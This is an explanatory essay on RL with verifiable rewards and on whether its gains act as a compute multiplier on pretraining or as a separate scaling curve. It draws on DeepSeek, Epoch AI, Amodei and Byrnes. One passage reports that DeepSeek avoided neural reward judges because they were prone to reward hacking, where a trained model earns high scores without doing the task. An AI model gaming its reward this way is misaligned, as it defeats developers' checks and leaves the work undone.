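# Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards: a new scaling curve or a compute multiplier?

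## How language models are trained and how returns to compute are measured

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR, or RL below) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. Since late 2024, AI developers have run this stage after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing.

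Both stages consume computation ("compute" for short). Researchers have measured how the results of pretraining improve with more compute, and many forecasts of AI progress rest on those measurements. RL may make pretraining compute go further by a fixed factor, or it may be a second use of compute with its own returns. A fixed factor would be a one-time gain, after which the old trend would continue from a higher level. If RL has its own returns curve, the early part of that curve may be a poor guide to the rest. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, asked the practical question of how to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL, and noted that nobody had yet quantified how the two interact.

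### From raw text to a model that answers

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The training text for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next.

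Suppose a text used in pretraining says that pens come in packs of 12 at £3 a pack, and continues "60 pens make 5 packs, so they cost £15". At each point in the text, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) writes the update rules of all the training stages in one common form, in which pretraining gives every token a weight of 1 regardless of quality. A worksheet with a wrong answer therefore counts as much as one with the right answer. Pretraining performance is measured by the loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower is better, and a model that always gave that token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

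A pretrained model continues text and doesn't always answer the question. Given the pen problem, it may write "£15" or a second question about pencils, because worksheets contain both. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers teach the model to answer by pairing instructions with good responses and training it on the responses. The update and the weight of 1 are the same as in pretraining, so the teaching comes entirely from the choice of examples. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used 939,344 prompts for this stage. The resulting model sets out its steps and gives an answer, though it may still get the sum wrong.

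### One step of reinforcement learning

RL needs only the question and the answer, 15, to train on the pen problem, not a worked solution. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training step in full. In each step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of 512. It samples each token at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ. Suppose that four of the 16 attempts at the pen problem end in 15, and the other twelve end in 180 (60 times 3), 5, or another wrong answer. A program extracts the final number from each attempt, compares it with 15, and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

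The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then scores each attempt against its own group:

score = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

With four successes in sixteen the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each successful attempt scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The algorithm changes the parameters so that the tokens of the successful attempts become more probable and the tokens of the failures less so, in proportion to those scores. GRPO also keeps any single step small: it gives no further credit once an attempt's probability has shifted by more than a set ratio, and it charges a penalty for drifting away from a recent copy of the model. (DeepSeek adds a reward for laying out the answer in the required format, which the example leaves out.)

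If all sixteen attempts succeed, or all sixteen fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. If exactly one succeeds, its score rises to 3.87. A problem is therefore useful only while the model solves it sometimes but not always. RL starts from a pretrained model because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a randomly initialised one would almost never earn a reward. The check covers only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches it through "12 plus 3 is 15" scores as well as one that counts the packs.

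The check has to be hard to fool because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. DeepSeek used rules to check answers in mathematics and logic, and it checked code by running it against tests. It avoided using a second neural network to judge reasoning tasks because it had found such judges prone to reward hacking, in which the trained model gets high scores without doing the task. Its main experiment repeated the training step 10,400 times, for about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 distinct problems.

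### Where the method and its name came from

The term RLVR comes from Lambert and colleagues. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of responses and uses its scores as the reward. Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model with a checking function that gives 10 points for a verifiably correct response and 0 for anything else. They called the method novel but acknowledged that it built on earlier work, including work on models that learn from their own successful solutions and on training with feedback from running code. The gains were modest. After SFT and a round of preference tuning, RLVR on about 30,000 prompts raised their 8-billion-parameter model's score from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems much like the one about pens. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

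OpenAI had already reported a far larger gain by then, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model o1 on 12 September 2024. o1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it was trained with RL to write a long chain of thought before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, averaged 12% (9.3% in a table in the same announcement). OpenAI also reported that o1 improved steadily with more RL and more thinking time, and that the constraints on scaling the approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining". It released charts and scores with the announcement but did not publish the training recipe.

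DeepSeek published a training recipe in January 2025, and the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September. Their experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from pretraining to RL without SFT, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL. That is the cleanest early evidence that verifiable rewards alone can produce a gain of this size, because the model was shown no worked reasoning after pretraining. DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, with SFT on a few thousand examples, then RL, then more SFT, then more RL. Shen and colleagues now describe pretraining, SFT and RL with verifiable rewards as the standard pipeline.

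### Counting compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues gave a rule of thumb for pretraining compute that is still used. Running a model with N parameters over one token takes about 2N FLOP, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more, so training takes about 6N FLOP per token. By this rule, training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

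In RL, the model first generates its own training data. By the same count, generating an attempt takes about 2N FLOP per token, and training on it takes about 6N. For a model with a billion parameters, sixteen 100-token attempts at the pen problem would take about 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP. "RL compute" includes both generation and training.

Developers pay for chips by the hour, so many reports give compute in GPU-hours, the number of chips times the hours they ran, instead of FLOP. The final RL runs of Lambert and colleagues took 65 hours on 8 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model, 60 hours on 48 GPUs for the 70-billion model and 46 hours on 256 GPUs for the 405-billion model. That makes 520, 2,880 and about 11,800 GPU-hours. GPU-hours do not convert to FLOP at a fixed rate. In RL, writing attempts is often the bottleneck, and in a simple set-up the chips that write them sit idle while other chips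 update the model. Shen and colleagues count FLOP because GPU time, although it measures what a run really cost, reflects the quality of the engineering as well as the properties of the method. A comparison of RL with pretraining can therefore give different results in FLOP and in GPU-hours.

### Why the curves have logarithmic axes

A returns curve plots performance against the compute spent on one input. Kaplan and colleagues fitted trends across eight orders of magnitude of compute, a range over which a linear axis would crowd all but the largest few runs together at the left edge. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase in compute the same width.

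A logarithmic compute axis can make diminishing returns look steady. Suppose a model scores 30% after 10²² FLOP, 40% after 10²³ and 50% after 10²⁴. The plot is a straight line, and researchers call the returns log-linear because each tenfold increase in compute adds the same ten points. But the last ten points took ten times as much compute as the ten before them. A straight line on this axis therefore means steeply diminishing returns per FLOP, and a curve that bends downward means returns are diminishing even faster. The axis also helps distinguish a compute multiplier from a new scaling curve, because a method that makes every FLOP count double (a compute multiplier of two) shifts the whole curve sideways by a fixed distance without changing its shape.

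### The pretraining scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that the loss fell as a power law in compute C, in proportion to C^(−0.05) when the developer chooses the model size well. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times lowers it by about 21%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports a gain of a few percent from doubling either the model's size or its data.

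Kaplan and colleagues also recommended in 2020 that a growing compute budget C go mostly toward bigger models, with model size growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded from more than 400 training runs that model size and training tokens should instead grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, both the model and its training text would be about 3.2 times larger. They traced the difference partly to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the steps taken as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length for all models, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. They had also worked mostly with much smaller models.

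Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. To test the result, Chinchilla was trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens (20 tokens per parameter), using about the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests because it divided that compute better between parameters and tokens. Forecasters count this sort of gain as a compute multiplier.

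Nobody has derived these laws from first principles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local empirical models because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. Extrapolating a law far beyond the runs that produced it assumes that the same regime will still apply.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Studies of RL usually plot the share of problems solved rather than loss, and that share depends on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@1 is the share solved in one attempt, which researchers estimate by averaging over many attempts. Pass@k is the share solved at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made pass@k standard for programming tasks in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, crediting earlier work for the idea. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

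The gap between pass@1 and pass@100 comes from problems that the model rarely solves. Chen and colleagues show three problems that Codex solves in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, which average to a pass@1 of 36%. With a hundred attempts, Codex is nearly certain to solve the first two and has a 39% chance of solving the third, so pass@100 is about 80%. The pen problem, solved in four of sixteen attempts, has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@16 of about 99%.

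Plugging the observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate of pass@k, as Chen and colleagues show. They instead draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one correct attempt: 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the pen problem with k = 2, this gives 45%, while the first formula gives 43.75%.

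Pass@k assumes that something can pick out the correct attempt, so it measures what the model can solve within k attempts. A user without an answer key will not get that accuracy. Majority voting needs no answer key, and it raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 samples.

Scores that measure the share of problems solved also level off in a way that loss does not, because they cannot exceed 100%. Chen and colleagues saw this before RL on checkable problems became prominent. Both pass@1 and pass@100 followed a smooth S-shape when plotted against model size on a logarithmic axis. Part of any flattening in a plot of RL results may therefore come from the test, which would flatten a plot of pretraining results too.

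## What a compute multiplier is and how to tell when a method is not one

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an example of a compute multiplier in 2025. A developer that finds a multiplier of two reaches 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, and 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes the passage in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* but disputes how much progress of this kind there has been. The method in Amodei's example is a multiplier because it cuts the cost by the same factor at both scores. A method that halved the cost of the 40% model but cut the cost of the 60% model by nine tenths would not be one.

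### The definition and four tests

Let P(C) be the score that the old method reaches with training compute C, and Q(C) the score that the new method reaches with the same compute. The new method is a compute multiplier of m if

Q(C) = P(mC), with the same m at every C.

With a multiplier of 4, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores as well as an old-method model trained with 4 × 10²³. On a logarithmic compute axis, a multiplier of m shifts the score curve sideways by log m. The definition implies four conditions, and a method can fail any of them.

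The factor has to be the same at every scale. If it is 4 for a small model and 20 for a large one, no single sideways shift turns one curve into the other.

A compute multiplier m has to be the same on every task. Effective compute (physical compute times the accumulated multipliers) is a single number, and forecasters who use it assume they can infer a model's capability from it. If the new model is equivalent to an old one with m times the compute, it should match that model on both a mathematics exam and a translation test. The gains in points can differ, because the old method's scaling curve may be steeper on one task than on the other.

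A compute multiplier has to be finite, so the old method must be able to reach the new method's score with some amount of compute. If the old method levels off at 60%, a multiplier can bring a model close to 60% with less compute but can't take it higher.

Finally, further compute has to earn the old returns. On a logarithmic compute axis, the slope of Q at C equals the slope of P at mC, which is the point where the old curve has the same score. So the next tenfold increase in compute buys the new model exactly what it would have bought an old model with that score. This is the condition about scale in another form. If m(C) is the factor measured at C, then

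d log m / d log C = (slope of Q at C ÷ slope of P at the same score) − 1,

which is zero only when the slopes match. It deserves separate mention because RL gives the developer two places to spend the next tenfold. If extra RL compute alone keeps raising the score, with pretraining held fixed, then m depends on how much RL the developer bought. A factor that grows with spending on a particular input is a returns curve for that input.

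### One method that passes and one that fails

Suppose the old method has log-linear returns of ten points per tenfold, and two new methods appear.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method | Method A | Factor for A | Method B | Factor for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 30% | 40% | 10 | 33% | 2 |
| 10²³ | 40% | 50% | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| 10²⁴ | 50% | 60% | 10 | 67% | 50 |

Each factor is the compute the old method would need to reach the new score, divided by the compute the new method used. Method B scores 67% at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the old method would need about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, so Method B's factor is about 50.

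Method A is a multiplier of ten, and it still gains ten points with each tenfold increase in compute. On a second task, the old method scores 20%, 35% and 50% at successive tenfold increases in compute, and A scores 35%, 50% and 65%. A is now ahead by 15 points instead of 10, but the multiplier is still ten. On a third task, the old method never exceeds 60%, and neither does A.

Method B gains 17 points per tenfold increase in compute on the main task, so its multiplier rises from 2 to 50. On the second task it changes nothing, so its multiplier is 1. On the third it scores 70%, which the old method doesn't reach with any amount of compute. Method B fails all four tests, but a researcher who compared the methods only on the main task at 10²³ FLOP would report a tenfold gain for both.

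A method can also fail to be a compute multiplier because its advantage shrinks with scale. One that scored 45%, 50% and 55% at the same three scales would have factors of about 32, 10 and 3. A forecaster who applied the small model's factor of 32 to the large model would overstate the method's advantage tenfold.

### The compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) call the factor at a single point the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, they compare two models trained with the same compute C, one trained as efficiently as possible with the old method and one that adds the new technique and reaches a higher score p*. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach p*, and the gain is C′/C. If a fitted curve P gives the old method's score at each level of compute,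 the gain is P⁻¹(p*)/C, where P⁻¹(p*) is the compute at which the curve reaches p*.

A new method has a compute-equivalent gain if the old method can reach the same score with enough compute. The new method is a compute multiplier only if that gain is the same in every other comparison.

Davidson and colleagues compared techniques applied after pretraining, such as tool use, better prompts and fine-tuning, by estimating how much extra training compute would give the same improvement. They worked only from published results, which rarely included a full curve of performance against training compute. Often they could only set a lower bound, by finding a small model with the technique that beat a larger one without it. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters produced 100 solutions and a second network picked the best. This beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter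 model that had taken an estimated 26 times more compute to train, so the gain was above 26. In another case, they interpolated from a result in which about 200 times more compute had raised a mathematics score by 20 points. A new way of training the checking network raised the score by 8 points, so they put the gain at 200^(8/20), or roughly 8.

Most of the techniques surveyed had gains above 5, and several had gains above 20. The one-time compute they required was typically less than 1% of that used in pretraining. But the gains varied greatly from task to task. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain above 20 on factual, mathematical and calendar questions but essentially none in translation, although it could use a translation tool. Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model with extra training on carefully cleaned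 scientific text, had an estimated gain of 5 on GSM8K and 1,700 on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. With majority voting over many answers, the estimate for MATH rose to 1.2 million.

Davidson and colleagues found some of these numbers implausibly high and suspected that their straight-line fit did not describe the real curve. They also warn that a very large compute gain may mean only that more pretraining does little for the task. On a log-linear curve, the base-10 logarithm of the compute gain is the number of points gained divided by the points that each tenfold increase in compute adds. A five-point improvement is therefore equivalent to 3.2 times as much compute if the old method gains ten points per tenfold increase, and 100,000 times as much if it gains one.

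A baseline that makes poor use of extra compute can also inflate a method's estimated gain. Their first estimates for chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason step by step) came from PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it was, and the estimated gains reached 9 times on GSM8K and more than 67 times on a letter puzzle. When they repeated the estimates with other models and mostly different tests, most gains fell between 1.2 and 2 times. One was 0.05 times because the larger model did worse on that test than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped the wrong way.

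The gain also has two definitions, which agree only for a true multiplier. One is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new score. The other is how many times less compute the new method needs to match the old score. For Method A at 10²³ FLOP, both are ten. For Method B, the old method would need ten times more compute to reach 50%, but the new method needs only 3.9 times less to reach the old 40%. Reports of a "tenfold" improvement do not always specify which definition they use.

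True multipliers should also multiply together, so a factor of 3 followed by a factor of 4 should move the curve as far as a factor of 12. Davidson and colleagues expected the combined compute-equivalent gain from several techniques aimed at the same task to be much less than the product of their separate gains, but they found too few studies to check.

### Performance in units of compute

The idea of turning a score into an amount of compute has an earlier, stricter version in RL research. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained agents from scratch to play video games and found that average score, the usual measure of success, was a poor quantity to plot against compute. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, the agent earns a point per enemy and ten more for finishing the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming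 and dodging, but averaging 15 or 20 takes little more. A plot of points against compute therefore bends because of how the game is scored.

Their solution was to use compute itself as the measure. They trained networks of many sizes and recorded, for each score, the least compute with which any of the sizes reached it. That minimum is the score's intrinsic performance. It has a useful property, which is that no rescaling of the points can change it, so long as better play still earns more. With this measure the results became regular. If N is the size of the network and E the amount of play it learns from, intrinsic performance I followed

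I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E),

where the other letters are constants fitted to each game. The formula has the same structure as the pretraining laws, with one term for a network that is too small and another for too little experience. It held reasonably well, after an early stretch of training, in three arcade-style games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2 and a toy task with handwritten digits.

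Davidson and colleagues note that a compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of two intrinsic performances. Along the frontier of best results, intrinsic performance equals compute by definition, so a plot of one against the other is a straight line whatever the returns are. Hilton and colleagues chose the measure for this reason, since they were studying how best to divide compute between network size and play. But neither intrinsic performance nor a compute-equivalent gain can show whether returns are steep or flat, which requires a measure that is not itself an amount of compute.

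*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses one such measure, a variant of Elo, the chess rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In StarPilot and another game, Craftax, its scaling laws predicted the performance of training runs up to a hundred times larger than those used to fit them. These agents also learned from scratch, so the result does not settle how RL behaves when it starts from a pretrained language model.

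### Two gains of about ten

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, a reasoning model, and claimed that its new pretraining recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute of the one used for its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) attributes the improvement to nine months of work on model architecture, optimisation and data selection. To measure it, Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the FLOP each recipe needed to reach a specific level of performance.

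This is probably as close to a textbook multiplier as a developer's announcement will come. Both recipes use the same input, pretraining compute, and the old one can clearly reach the same level of performance. The figure also excludes RL, since Meta treats pretraining, RL and reasoning at answer time as three separate axes of scaling. The announcement does not establish whether the factor is constant, because Meta reports a saving at only one level of performance, from small models, and does not give the factor at other scales or on separate tasks.

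Outsiders have little information with which to check the claim. Fortune (2026) attributed the figure to the company, and *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

Even a change to pretraining may not have a constant multiplier. Byrnes gives the example of the Transformer, the architecture of today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM, around 2018. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Suppose it was N times more efficient than the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times more efficient at the scale of 2025. An analyst comparing the two designs at each date would record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even if nobody had improved an algorithm in those seven years.

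The other figure of about ten concerns RL. Ho and Berg (2025), writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. They fitted an S-curve from pretraining compute to GPQA Diamond score, using the OpenAI GPT models for which they had both. They then found the point on the curve that matched o1's score at its highest reasoning setting and divided the compute there by GPT-4o's. Reasoning models of this generation probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on, far less than the ninefold increase in pretraining compute that the estimate gives for the same gain on this test.

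The calculation gives a compute-equivalent gain as Davidson and colleagues define the term, and Ho and Berg call it one. It compares a single pair of models at a single scale, so it cannot show whether the factor would still be 9 for a larger model. It also combines the effect of o1's RL training with the effect of spending longer on each answer.

Ho and Berg could test whether the factor stayed constant across tasks, and it did not. They repeated the estimate on MATH and on a mock version of the AIME mathematics exam, first with several settings of o1 and with its successor, o3, and then with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its largest thinking budget, had a gain four times higher on the mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. The GPT models gained more on the mock AIME than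 on MATH, but the Claude models gained more on MATH.

About a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had matched pairs of models showed essentially no improvement. GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a benchmark of creative fiction showed very little. Ho and Berg think one reason is that a program can check a mathematics answer but cannot easily check a short story, though they acknowledge counterexamples. If they are right, the gain from RL depends on whether developers could build a reward for the task or for something close to it, whereas the gain from a compute multiplier would not.

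The estimate also depends on the fitted curve. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, if a tenfold increase in compute raises a score from 50% to 75%, the next tenfold increase raises it to 90%, and going from 90% to 99% takes about 150 times as much compute. Small errors in a score near the ceiling therefore cause large errors in the compute equivalent. Ho and Berg also did not separate better pretraining methods from larger pretraining runs. Some of the GPT series' apparent return to compute came from better methods, so their curve probably overstates the return to compute and understates the gain from reasoning. They also had to guess which models shared a base (o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o). They call the numbers highly uncertain but still regard them as fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks.

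A factor of 9, estimated at a single scale, seems a reasonable summary of what o1 gained on GPQA Diamond. It does not support multiplying a model's effective compute by 9 in general, and the same Epoch AI analysis contains the evidence against doing so.

### Whether RL is an efficiency gain at all

Byrnes goes further and leaves RL out of efficiency accounting. He sorts progress in language models into five groups. The first is improvements to the core learning algorithm, which he thinks have added less than a factor of ten since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself. The next three are techniques for handling longer texts, optimisations for particular hardware, and better data. The last group, which he describes as "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'", includes RL from human feedback, RLVR and the long reasoning it makes possible, tools, and image handling. He considers these changes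 important but does not count them toward claims that training efficiency doubles every so many months.

Byrnes also breaks down the savings behind nanochat, a small open model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs about $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so for GPT-2. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware supplied a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, hardware-specific optimisation 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600. All four reduce the cost of reaching the same level of performance. He is also wary of counting gains twice. If a developer buys more chips, sees their utilisation drop from 60% to 40% and then works it back up to 60%, it might record a 1.5-fold multiplier on top of the new chips, although utilisation is the same as before the purchase.

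Byrnes gives little direct argument for keeping RLVR out of such products. He comes closest at the end of his essay, where he distinguishes doing the same thing more efficiently from trying to do something different. Someone who shares that intuition would add that RL trains a model on a different signal, using data the model generates itself, and that a model pretrained on more text differs from a reasoning model even when their scores match. Byrnes says he wrote the essay quickly and has no experience training language models.

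On GPQA Diamond his position looks too strong. Larger pretraining runs were already raising scores on that test, so asking how much more pretraining would match o1 compares two ways of raising the same score. He has the stronger argument on tests where more pretraining was achieving little or where RL made no difference. Epoch AI can calculate a pretraining equivalent for nearly any test with enough data, but the equivalents vary too much to give a single efficiency figure for RL. His classification also treats RLVR as the same kind of thing on every task, a weakness the four tests avoid. Whether RLVR acts like an efficiency gain depends on the task, and may depend on how much RL compute the developer has already used.

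### When the equivalent might be infinite

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI algorithms while the amount of compute stays fixed. They measure progress in effective compute and take its recent growth to be about tenfold a year, so thirty years of progress at that rate is thirty factors of ten. They think algorithms are unlikely to supply that much within a year, and suggest that a more plausible route is a major paradigm shift that brings massive progress "without significant increases in effective compute".

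A reader of the post that accompanied the paper found the phrase contradictory. The reader argued that if a new paradigm makes AI more capable, it increases effective compute by definition, because effective compute is measured by how much more compute the old paradigm would need to reach the same performance. The reader added that the post might have meant that this amount is infinite, because the old paradigm could not reach that performance with any amount of compute.

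The post's author replied that the answer depends on which paradigm is used to measure effective compute. He imagined a new paradigm in which each doubling of compute adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase adds today. Effective compute could then grow by more than ten orders of magnitude as measured by the old paradigm, while the same progress might look like only a couple of orders of magnitude as measured by the new one.

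The arithmetic supports him. If one doubling of compute in the new paradigm matches a thousandfold increase in the old one, a hundredfold increase (about 6.6 doublings) would match an increase of roughly twenty orders of magnitude. His imagined paradigm is far from meeting the condition that further compute brings the old returns, because its slope on a logarithmic axis is about ten times steeper. The equivalent in old compute is still finite, but it grows with every further doubling, so it no longer depends on the new method alone.

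A method has no finite compute multiplier if the old curve has a ceiling below the new score. Davidson and colleagues encountered this in 2023 with programs that turn a language model into an agent able to run code and browse the web. They declined to give a compute-equivalent gain for these programs because no larger model could do those tasks at all without one.

The same problem can arise in practice when a gain is finite but very large. Ho and Berg point out that the equivalent pretraining run may then be a "purely fictional hypothetical", because there isn't enough text for a run many factors of ten larger than the biggest so far. Developers could fill the gap with synthetic text, but that would probably change the scaling curve used for comparison.

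None of this affects the GPQA estimate, since a developer could carry out a training run with nine times GPT-4o's compute. It matters more on benchmarks where additional pretraining had nearly stopped helping. Epoch AI found that models without reasoning training were improving fairly slowly on the mock AIME, while reasoning models scored far above their trend. A compute multiplier estimated from such a shallow curve is large and sensitive to small errors, and it is hard to tell whether more pretraining could reach the same score at all.

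Davidson and Houlden's model assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep adding as much capability as it has in the past. They say this would be too optimistic if developers had to start using a lot of compute to generate high-quality training data, and too pessimistic if new algorithms had "more favourable scaling properties". Both could be true of RL on checkable problems, because the language model uses compute to generate its own training data, and the early returns to that compute may be steeper than those of pretraining.

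## The claim that reinforcement learning began a new curve, and its cheap start

Dario Amodei made the case for a new curve in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1. The compute-multiplier example that Byrnes quotes comes from the same essay. Amodei wanted to show that DeepSeek's cheap models had not made American limits on chip sales to China pointless, so he had to explain how DeepSeek could match o1 so soon and for so little money. His explanation rests on three "dynamics" of AI development.

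### Amodei's three dynamics

He begins with scaling laws, which hold that, all else equal, more training gives smoothly better results across a range of cognitive tasks. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, a gain of 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

He calls the effect of better methods "shifting the curve". He says every frontier company regularly finds compute multipliers, many of them around 1.2, some around 2 and occasionally one around 10. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms shifted the curve by a factor of 1.68 a year, which doubles about every 16 months. By 2025 he guessed the factor was about 4 a year, which doubles every six months, partly because the older figure left out hardware and engineering efficiency. Companies still spend as much as before,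 or more, to train a better model, because a smarter one is worth so much to them.

He uses "shifting the paradigm" to mean a change in what companies scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining. In 2024 they began to scale RL on chains of thought as a second stage, which greatly improved performance on mathematics, coding competitions and similar reasoning. Every company was still spending little on this stage, and going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains". Companies were already working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. He called the moment a "crossover point", at which several companies could produce a good reasoning model if they started from a strong pretrained one. He expected this period to end quickly as everyone moved up the curve.

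### Four premises

Whether RL began a new curve, in a sense that would matter to a forecaster, depends on four premises:

1. RL is a separate input with its own returns, so more of it raises scores while pretraining stays fixed.
2. The early gains are large and cost little.
3. The returns later flatten.
4. No constant multiplier on pretraining compute describes the result.

Amodei states outright that RL is a separate input and that its early gains are cheap. He only implies that the curve flattens, when he says that the paradigm can make big gains quickly because it is early on its curve. Flattening could mean only that gains per dollar shrink, as they do with log-linear returns, or that the line on a logarithmic axis also bends, as it does on an S-curve. The crossover point requires only shrinking gains per dollar. Experiments that vary RL compute directly are needed to determine whether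 the line also bends. Amodei doesn't argue for the last premise, though he does discuss RL separately from compute multipliers.

One premise can be false while another is true. RL might have its own returns but be expensive from the start, or it might start cheap and follow a curve that never bends. The cheap start is the easiest premise to check because it depends on what companies paid.

### Why the first tenfold increases cost so little

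Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and adds increasing amounts of RL. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in May 2025 that the compute used in frontier training runs was growing about fourfold a year. The last column of the table shows how long a total budget growing at that rate would take to cover each step.

| RL compute | Total compute | Increase in the total | Time to grow into it |
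|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 200 | 82% | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% | 15 months |

RL compute grows tenfold at every step. If each step adds ten points to a score, the first ten points take 9 units of additional compute, the next ten take 90 and the ten after that take 900. The first step is a small part of the training budget, but the third multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Another tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by about nine, nearly as much as a tenfold increase in all training compute.

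So the first increases in RL compute would add little to the total even if RL had exactly the same slope as pretraining, because pretraining used far more compute. A starting ratio of 1 to 100 is realistic. Until about September 2024, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

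The table keeps pretraining fixed at 100, but a developer whose total budget is under 200 could cut pretraining to make room for RL. OpenAI seems to have done something like this with GPT-5.

### What the first reasoning models cost

The best evidence comes from DeepSeek. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training the base model behind R1 took 2.788 million GPU-hours. Pretraining used 2.664 million of these, extending the length of text the model can handle used 119,000, and all later training (post-training) used 5,000, or under 0.2% of the total.

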